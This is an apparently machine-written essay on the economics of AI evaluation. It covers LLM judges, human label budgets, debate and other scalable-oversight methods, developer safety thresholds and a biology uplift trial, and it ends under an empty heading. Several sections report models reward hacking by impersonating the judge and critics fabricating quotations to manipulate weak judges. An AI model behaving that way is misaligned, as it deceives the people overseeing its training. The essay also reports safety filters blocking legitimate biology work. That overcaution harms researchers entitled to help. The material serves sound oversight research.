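Whether a better judge is worth its price depends on the cost of grading a whole piece of work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They broke the task into 8,316 requirements, each graded pass or fail. To test possible judges, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated those grades as correct.

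The table shows the cost of grading one attempt and the judge's F1 score, which penalises both wrong passes and wrong failures. A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49. The cost of human grading is an estimate based on 12 hours at $100 an hour.

| Grader | Cost per attempt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 |
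| o1 | $830 | 0.84 |
| Human expert | $1,200 | 1 by assumption |

All of these models are now far behind the best, but the comparison still shows how poorly price can predict quality. Using o1 instead of o3-mini costs another $764 and adds 0.01 to the score. The researchers sensibly chose o3-mini but acknowledged that it was less accurate than an expert. Grading all 20 papers with o3-mini costs $1,320, compared with about $24,000 for human graders. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the whole evaluation at about $9,500, so human grading would cost far more than running the agent.

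Using the cheap judge still requires experts. Each list of requirements took tens of hours of work and had to satisfy one of the paper's original authors. At $100 an hour, 30 hours would cost $3,000, though a developer pays this only once because the list can be reused for every model.

The judge was also wrong on about one requirement in six. Even over hundreds of requirements, random mistakes can shift the total score. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 17% of failures and wrongly fails 17% of passes. A submission that meets 20% of the requirements then scores 30%, because it has many more failures than passes, so more requirements are wrongly passed than wrongly failed. A submission that meets 40% scores 43%. The two are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 13.

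Starace and colleagues suggest that PaperBench could help measure how well a model works alone, for use in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model scored 50%. If an AI judge gave the model 20%, human graders probably wouldn't change the decision, so there would be little reason to pay for them. If it gave 47%, human grading could be well worth the extra $22,700.

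### How to split a fixed budget

Usually the developer can afford some human labels but not enough for everything. Suppose it wants an average score over several tasks. Task q counts for a share w_q of the total, its individual grades have a standard deviation σ_q, and a label for it costs c_q. If the task gets n_q labels, the variance of the final score is

Σ w_q² σ_q² / n_q

For a fixed budget, this is smallest when the number of labels for each task is proportional to

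w_q σ_q / √c_q

More labels go to tasks that count for more, vary more or cost less to label.

If two equally important tasks have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.1 and equal label costs, splitting 500 labels evenly gives a variance of 0.25 × (0.16/250 + 0.01/250) = 0.00017. The rule gives the first task 400 labels and the second 100, which lowers the variance to 0.25 × (0.16/400 + 0.01/100) = 0.000125, a drop of about 26%. The developer could instead use the rule to match the even split's precision with only 368 labels. If labels for the first task required a doctor and cost four times as much, that task should get twice as many labels as the second, rather than four times as many.

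This rule is for estimating an average, so it suits evaluation better than training. For training, Lambert describes research in which people label a set of difficult comparisons and an AI labels the rest.

### Correcting AI grades with a human sample

A developer can also combine the two kinds of grade. Prediction-powered inference takes AI grades for a large number of items and uses a random sample of human grades to correct them. The estimate is

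human average in the sample + λ × (AI average overall − AI average in the sample)

where λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI's grades count. Suppose an AI judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People grade 400 of them at random and pass 58%, while the judge passed 69% of the same 400. With λ at 1, the estimate is 58 + (70 − 69) = 59%. The judge was about 11 points too lenient, and the human sample removes that bias.

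The AI grades still help, because people only need to measure how far off the judge is, and this may vary less than the grades. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of the sample, the 400 human grades give about the same precision as 700 would without the AI. A judge whose grades correlate with human grades at 0.5 reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 25%, and one that correlates at 0.8 reduces it by at most 64%. Both figures assume that AI grades are almost free. The method also assumes that the human grades are right on average and that the items people grade are similar to the rest.

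To divide human labels among several tasks, the developer needs to know where the AI is least reliable, which it can learn only by buying human labels. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start with a few labels per task and then buy one at a time. Each new label goes to the task where it should reduce the error most per dollar, with a bonus for tasks whose difficulty is still uncertain. (They weight each task's squared error by its importance, so importance enters their version of the rule as a square root.)

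In a simulation with 100 tasks, this method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, it reduced the number of labels needed by at most 4.5%, or by at most 6.9% compared with an even split that used people alone. The AI tried to predict each respondent's answers, but on 21 of the questions it predicted the same answer for everyone, which gave no information about how people differed.

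The lower figure is probably the better guide for a developer whose tasks are about equally hard to grade. On the real survey, even the best allocation, chosen with perfect knowledge of the difficulties, was only about 10% better than an even split. In tests where Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty very unequal, their method reduced the error by up to 40%. A developer that needs doctors for one task and ordinary raters for another may therefore gain more than the survey suggests, but nobody has shown this yet for grading AI models.

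### More items or more raters

The developer also has to decide how many people should grade each item. If n items each get k raters, and different people grade different items, the variance of the average grade is

V_items / n + V_raters / (n × k)

V_items measures how much the items really differ, and V_raters measures how much people differ over the same item. With 1,000 labels, differences between raters add the same variance to the average whether one person grades each of 1,000 items or five people grade each of 200, but differences between items add five times as much with 200 items. If V_items and V_raters are equal, the total variance is three times as large with 200 items. When items are free, one rater per item is therefore best for estimating an average.

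Items are not always free, especially when each one is a long run by an AI agent. The best number of raters is then roughly

√[(cost of an item / cost of a rating) × (V_raters / V_items)]

If an item costs $90 and a rating $10, and the two variances are equal, three raters per item is the best choice.

Several raters are also useful when each grade matters. If two people agree on 75% of comparisons, their errors are independent and one answer is in fact better, each person is right about 85% of the time. A majority of three is right about 94% of the time. This would be valuable for checking an AI judge, because a wrong human grade makes a good judge seem wrong. For training, a developer could use 3,000 ratings to produce either 1,000 labels that are 94% right or 3,000 that are 85% right. The better choice may depend on how much label noise degrades the reward model.

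A developer that has only one person grade each item cannot tell whether people disagree. It could measure disagreement without tripling the bill by having two or three people grade a tenth of the items.

### What an average hides

The 94% calculation assumed that one answer really was better. But if 60% of users want a short reply and 40% want a detailed one, a majority vote with enough raters will always label the short reply as better. More raters make the label more stable without making it right for the other 40%. Some early projects had raters choose among eight levels of preference, then reduced the choice to "A" or "B" for training, which also discarded how strongly people felt.

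The information lost by combining ratings can matter more in a safety test. Suppose nine raters find a reply about medicines harmless, but the tenth, a pharmacist, notices that the dose is dangerous. The average is 90% harmless, and the majority vote is "harmless". Two replies can also average 3 out of 5 when every rater gave the first a 3 but the ratings for the second were split evenly between 1 and 5.

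Lambert lists it as an open question whether developers should treat disagreement between raters as noise or as a signal. It is probably both, and an average grade alone cannot distinguish them. Developers could keep the individual grades and ask dissenters for their reasons at little cost compared with buying the grades. They could then send disputed items to an expert, or decide openly whose preference should count. An AI judge is less useful here, since *EuroExec* found that its grades were "too crisp" to reflect the range of human opinion.

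### Who decides on the mix

Developers buy much of their human data from outside companies. Lambert says a typical contract for preference labels lasts about six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. At the prices above, that buys roughly 50,000 to 500,000 labels. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the labels arrive in weekly batches. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration and expects to discard more of the data from that period. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, but sometimes it does not.

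A buyer of human labels commits most of the money before it knows whether they will help. Vendors are short of raters, plan their work weeks or months ahead, and favour large or famous customers. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that no final model used. AI labels are much easier to try and abandon, and Lambert advises new teams to start with them and larger operations to add human raters later.

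Academic studies have found AI preference labels about as good as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as a major competitive advantage. They may have seen gains they do not publish, or they may be paying for a benefit that has mostly disappeared. Lambert says the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown. The book describes post-training teams, who refine a model after its initial training, as the users of the data, but does not identify who sets the balance. It is clearer who decided for PaperBench, where the researchers picked the $66 judge themselves and published its errors.

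The developer pays for the labels, but users get a model that has learned its raters' mistakes. To check for these mistakes, an outsider would need to compare the model's behaviour with the instructions the raters received. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders do not know how the company turns it into instructions for raters.

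## Paying for debate and other scalable oversight before it is proven

Human raters and AI judges can reward only what they recognise as good work, which is a problem when the model they are grading knows more than they do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition mathematics and let a weaker model decide which solutions to reward. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The rewards kept rising while fewer of the final answers were correct, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

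Kenton, Janzer and colleagues could see the decline because they had the correct answers, which they kept out of training. A developer that wants a model to design experiments or summarise long documents usually has no correct answers to compare against. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, use additional AI systems to help the judge, at extra cost.

### Debate, consultancy and critiques

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The developer then trains the models to win. Suppose one model says a long program is secure and its opponent replies that line 814 accepts any password. The judge can check line 814 without understanding the rest. If exposing a lie is generally easier than defending one, training should favour honest answers.

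Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may question it. The experimenters normally assign the answer and make it wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

A critique is simpler than either. One model answers, a second points out flaws, and the judge decides. OpenAI studied AI-written critiques in 2022 and 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but that the critics sometimes invented problems.

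### What the help costs

The table shows what each method needs after the model has produced its answer. The word limits come from the critiques used by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues and from the debates and consultancies in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

| Method | Model calls per verdict, with an AI judge | Extra text for the judge to read |
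|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment | 1 | None |
| One critique | 2 | Up to 150 words |
| Consultancy, three rounds | 6 or 7 | Up to 900 words |
| Debate, three rounds | 7 | Up to 900 words |

If each call costs a cent, 10,000 verdicts cost $100 by direct judgment, $200 with a critique and $700 with a debate. Better debates cost more. For their main results, Khan and colleagues had the models write 16 drafts of every speech, or 96 per debate, and used the most persuasive draft of each. *Debating for Better Reasoning*, a 2025 study of debates about images, adds that each new kind of task needs its own debating guidelines.

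Human judges cost much more. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, kept 21 after training and a test, and used more than a thousand hours of their time. The judges made 6,476 judgments, roughly one every nine minutes. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each judgment costs about $3, so 10,000 would cost about $30,000.

Debate also makes training slower. In the mathematics experiment, the same model learned to write both solutions and critiques, so only about half of each batch improved its solutions. The researchers also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. As a result, debate needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy. Using a separate model for each role would have doubled the memory required.

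### Early results with a hidden text

The most encouraging early numbers come from Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments. A judge who had not read a science-fiction story had to choose between two answers to a question about it. The debaters had read the story and could support their arguments with quotations, which a software tool checked against the text.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
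|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate clearly helped. But human judges gained 18 of their 28 points with just a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, probably because they learned something about the story from the quotations. Adding an opponent gained another 10 points for human judges and 22 for AI judges.

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This matters because training would make both more persuasive. However, the models were GPT-4-Turbo and others of its time, and the judge's only disadvantage was not having read the story. An AI judge that could read it scored 92.5% without any debate, so a developer who can give the judge the text should do so.

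### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct judgment on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions each. The experiments took about five million model calls. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned which answer to argue for. It also beat direct judgment when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over direct judgment.

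*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes consultancy as the standard comparison in debate experiments. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the model argues for a random answer, which a real assistant would not do. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also tested models that chose their own side. In open consultancy, judges were equally convinced whether the model had chosen correctly or not, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent present, judges were much better at spotting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

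Elasky and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps. A strong model solved programming problems or abstract visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges in a way that gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and compared debate with open consultancy.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score with debate |
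|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B and 35B | Programming | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss, 120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had a critic's arguments to summarise. Where debate worked, most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so the developer could use a single critique and skip the rebuttals.

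Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage and the judge's checking before adopting debate. This test is sensible and takes few resources, although five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In a later analysis, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must be above a certain ability level. That is discouraging for a method meant to help judges who are much less capable than the models they supervise.

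In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. They compared debate with three other games, such as one in which the overseer had to detect hidden flaws in code. For a given gap, debate gave the overseer the highest success rate, but success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger. Their debates assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, but two copies of one model might cooperate instead.

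### People who start with the wrong answer

Khan's judges had no reason to favour either answer about an unfamiliar story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who already had opinions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Roughly half the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose one statement from a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

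Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but those judges still got more than four in ten questions wrong, when a coin toss would have got five in ten wrong. The consultancy group also started ten points higher. The five experiments had 507 people in total, about a hundred in each, so the nine-point difference between the two final scores could easily be chance.

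A weighted vote among three to seven judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but the extra judges multiply the most expensive part of the process.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the results.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, also found that debate helped people, by 6.9 points, while consultancy did not. With debate, AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. The AI judges may have done better simply because they knew more about COVID-19 from their training data. A developer cannot assume from either experiment that debate would still help if AI judges replaced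 the human ones.

### Training with a critic

All these experiments tested debate on finished models, although the 2018 proposal was about training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence so far that debate can improve training. They trained one version of their model on the weaker judge's verdicts alone. When they trained the other version, a critic attacked each solution in at most 150 words before the judge decided, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rated the solution lower.

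Adding the critic raised peak accuracy on new problems from 72.6% to 74.7%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer, whereas without the critic it declined after peaking. Training on the correct answers, which would be impossible for most tasks that interest safety researchers, reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on the correct answers.

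Two percentage points is a small gain for the extra computing. The stability is worth more, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the critic fabricated quotations and used capital letters. A rebuttal from the first model restored much of the lost accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to manipulation of the judge unless the developer restricts the players. They also used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it learned only slowly.

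It is still unclear whether a developer needs to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used repeated sampling in place of training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The researchers then studied what happened when the judge's favourite solutions won.

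On programming problems, selecting the answers the judge rated highest reduced accuracy when the judge had no help. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the critic's most persuasive criticisms made no measurable difference. If the same holds in real training, a developer could instruct an existing model to criticise and avoid the difficulties of training two roles together. Yet in preliminary runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, untrained critics did no better than no critic. This evidence probably deserves more weight because it comes from actual training, but whether critics need training remains unsettled.

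Arcadia Alignment also compared debate with giving the first model as much extra thinking as the whole debate would have used. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on formal mathematical proofs.

### What the theorems assume

Theory gives a much more optimistic account of the judge's workload. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or yes-or-no facts, a judge must inspect to settle a debate correctly. For a computation made up of s elementary steps, the number is at most

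log₂(s) + 3

In a debate about a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. One debater writes down the result of every step. The other names a step that is wrong, which takes 20 bits because there are about a million to choose from. The judge then reads that step's claimed result and two inputs, which takes three more bits, and checks whether they agree. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit.

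The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the second debater always finds any error. The question must also have a precise answer that a computation can produce, whereas a question like "Is this experiment well designed?" has no agreed list of steps to check.

Real debaters have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit by hiding an error where it would take too long to find. Elizabeth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, tries to solve it. A prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover picks the claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. The estimator only has to give reasonable probabilities, not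 locate the hidden error.

The guarantee still requires that small errors in those probabilities do not overturn the main claim, and that the estimator responds to the prover as well as possible. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles and found that the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed little information. They attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But their model had only one billion parameters, and the untrained version sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment gives reason to be cautious about the assumptions, but it is weak evidence about how a much larger model would behave.

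*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could follow the rules and tell the truth while disclosing information that it should have kept private. A developer would need other safeguards to prevent this.

### Scoring the method without an answer key

Researchers can score debate on mathematics, programming and reading questions, but not on a research plan that even experts struggle to evaluate. Expert panels on AI catastrophes face the same obstacle.

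If a developer tests debate on checkable problems, the results may not carry over to problems that can't be checked. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues warn that flattering or plausible arguments may be harder to tell from sound ones where no mathematical fact can settle the dispute. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which reports an experiment with human debaters, also raises the possibility that on some questions both sides' best arguments would be too complex for the judge to follow.

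### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team, Superalignment, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team.

Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the 20%. Its leadership repeatedly refused the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips used for training, even though the team was far below its promised share. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker report that the team received only 1 to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware. In a letter written after the team was disbanded, OpenAI described the 20% as a commitment to AI safety rather than to Superalignment.

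The promise was also vague. Quartz reported that, according to one of Fortune's sources, OpenAI never specified whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI "had secured" as of 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

Unlike the US intelligence agencies' prediction market, Superalignment had leaders and a stated budget, but the people who controlled the chips could refuse each request. The same chips could also train or run products, whose benefits were immediate and easy to measure. It would have been harder to ignore a promise to deliver a fixed number of chips by a fixed date, with an outsider able to check delivery.

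### Public money and what developers use

Governments now pay for some of the research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the project also had £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services. The institute later added £12 million and announced the first 60 grants. The total of £27 million averages about £450,000 per project.

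This money covers alignment research in general, including scalable oversight. The funders include the British and Canadian governments, charities, and AI companies such as Anthropic. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, according to the grants website Granted AI. Developers are therefore helping to pay for research into methods they may later have to adopt.

Irving, who co-invented debate, is the institute's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2026 theorem. He is well qualified to judge proposals about debate, but he also has an interest in its success. At the launch he called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

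*Comprehension Audits* noted a lack of documented production use of these methods by developers. Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment was research, as was the project described in Anthropic (2023), in which a trained judge evaluated entire debates. Anthropic expected that judging entire debates would make the process less brittle but some questions "extremely expensive to resolve".

### Before or after cheap oversight fails

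The mathematics experiment provides the best argument for paying early. The model without a critic was getting worse, but its rewards made it seem to be improving. On tasks without an answer key, a developer that waits for cheap oversight to fail visibly could miss the failure. Research also takes time. Eight years passed between the first proposal of debate and the evidence that it could reduce reward hacking in training, and that result depended on details, such as word limits, that the researchers discovered by trial and error. A developer that began this research only after a serious failure might have to keep using the broken method for years.

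A developer could still reasonably wait before adopting debate. The measured gain in peak accuracy is about two points, a single critique may provide most of the benefit, and a better judge or more thinking time may cost less. Experimental results also go out of date quickly, and those from GPT-4-Turbo are weak evidence about which debate format would suit the models of 2026. Debate could even do harm, because a badly designed version trains a critic to deceive its judge.

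Much of this disagreement disappears once research and adoption are priced separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that £27 million of research has a 10% chance of producing a method that works. Suppose there is also a 25% chance that developers will need it before a later programme could deliver one, and that having it would then prevent £2 billion of harm. The expected benefit in millions of pounds is

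0.10 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 50

The research is worth funding on these figures, though it would not be if the chance of success were 5%. A single developer that bore 30% of the harm would expect to gain only £15 million, so it would not fund the research by itself. This is a good reason for governments and several companies to share the cost, even if none of them is ready to use debate in production.

A developer that delays adoption needs a way to tell whether its current judge is failing. It could have experts answer 300 hard questions, keep those questions out of training, and regularly compare the judge's verdicts with the experts' answers. At ten hours a question and $120 an hour, the experts' answers would cost $360,000. If rewards rose while accuracy on those questions fell, the developer could run Elasky and colleagues' test to see whether a critic would help. The comparison would not reveal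 failures on work that the experts cannot check either.

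## How laboratories choose between a human trial, a cheaper test and a precaution

A developer can use 300 expert-checked questions to test whether its AI judge still works, but not whether its model would help a beginner make a biological weapon, because that depends on what people manage to do with the model's advice. Many developers have set capability thresholds for dangers of this kind, promising to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies, and nine of those policies include thresholds.

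When a new model comes close to a threshold, the developer has three options. It can run an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without help from the model. It can rely on automated tests and expert opinion, which are cheaper and quicker. Or it can add the safeguards required above the threshold without finding out whether the model has passed it.

### Thresholds without numbers

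Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher, CB-2, covers models that could replace a world-leading specialist in a well-funded team developing a new weapon. OpenAI's "High" level covers models that could meaningfully help novices make known threats, and its "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

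None of these definitions contains a number, so even if a perfect trial showed that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, the developer would still have to decide whether the increase was significant. The baselines also differ. OpenAI's is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for its higher threshold, is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Experimenters can keep a control group from using AI, but they cannot easily give it the internet of 2021.

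### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against weapons misuse and model theft. The company had not used these safeguards for any earlier release, and it said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed them.

Anthropic did have some evidence from a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. A good plan is still a long way from a weapon, but Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. When it cleared the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had also warned that the next ones might need more protection. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety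 Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing the safeguards at that point. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without them, under the ordinary level, ASL-2.

Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not determined to be "sufficiently far below" it. Under such a rule, a developer that cannot tell whether a model has reached the threshold must apply the safeguards, whereas the opposite rule would expose the public to a risk that nobody had measured. Anthropic also said that acting early let it practise with the safeguards before it needed them, and it kept the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model did not require them.

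The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI filters that read users' requests and the model's answers and block those that could help with such a weapon. The filters sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and they required extra computing, which Anthropic called "moderate". Its researchers had reported in January 2025 that an early version added about 24% to the cost of running a model. The company also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model.

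Anthropic could reduce these costs by changing its own standard. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change may have been sensible, because a skilled insider is very hard to stop, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. No one outside the company had to approve the change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the day of the release, pointed out that such policies were voluntary.

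OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the system "High" in biology, which requires safeguards before release under its Preparedness Framework, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had left its rating open, while OpenAI treated its system as if it had crossed the threshold. Both companies applied stricter safeguards without waiting for a laboratory trial.

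Delaying a release can make a human trial more expensive than the precaution it might show to be unnecessary. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will earn $100 million a month until a successor replaces it on a fixed date, and that safeguards cost $5 million a month in computing and lost customers. Holding the model back for a two-month trial would lose $200 million in sales, while six months of safeguards would cost $30 million. The developer would choose the safeguards even if it knew the trial would show they were unnecessary.

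### What a precaution costs the users

Much of the burden falls on people whose harmless requests the filters stop. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filters passed questions on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

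A small average can hide a large burden on biologists. Two months later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work such as virology and toxicology that could also help someone make a weapon (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A cut that large suggests most of the blocks had been unnecessary, although Anthropic may also have accepted a little more risk.

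The company can also limit the burden by checking who the user is instead of what they ask. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical organisations to apply for Mythos, which is the same model as Fable but has looser filters. A laboratory that passes the check gets its answers, but a student or an amateur may not be able to apply.

### A trial with 153 novices

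Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for a human trial before adding safeguards, though a research group was already running one at the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a real laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models included Opus 4 and ran without their safety filters. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

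The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Most of the other results slightly favoured AI. On the core task that the most people completed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.42-fold benefit from AI on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this model only after seeing how few people had finished, so its result deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

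Participants in this trial attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not counting the laboratory, materials and staff. The funders commented on the design but had no authority over it. They included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up.

### What the null result rules out

The trial could not rule out a large effect of AI in either direction. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the data fit anything from a three-quarters fall in the success rate to a rise of more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula,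 reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this trial had.

The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 probably did not triple an untrained person's chance of completing these tasks, but a much smaller effect could still justify safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without AI there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a novice causes a biological disaster costing $1 trillion. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the expected harm would rise by $400 million a year. Safeguards costing $60 million a year would be worth having even if they prevented only a fifth of that increase.

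The setting also differed from a real attack, in some ways making the work easier and in others making it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could carry out a whole project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study the tasks at home. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker would presumably try harder, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

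### Cheaper evidence pointed the other way

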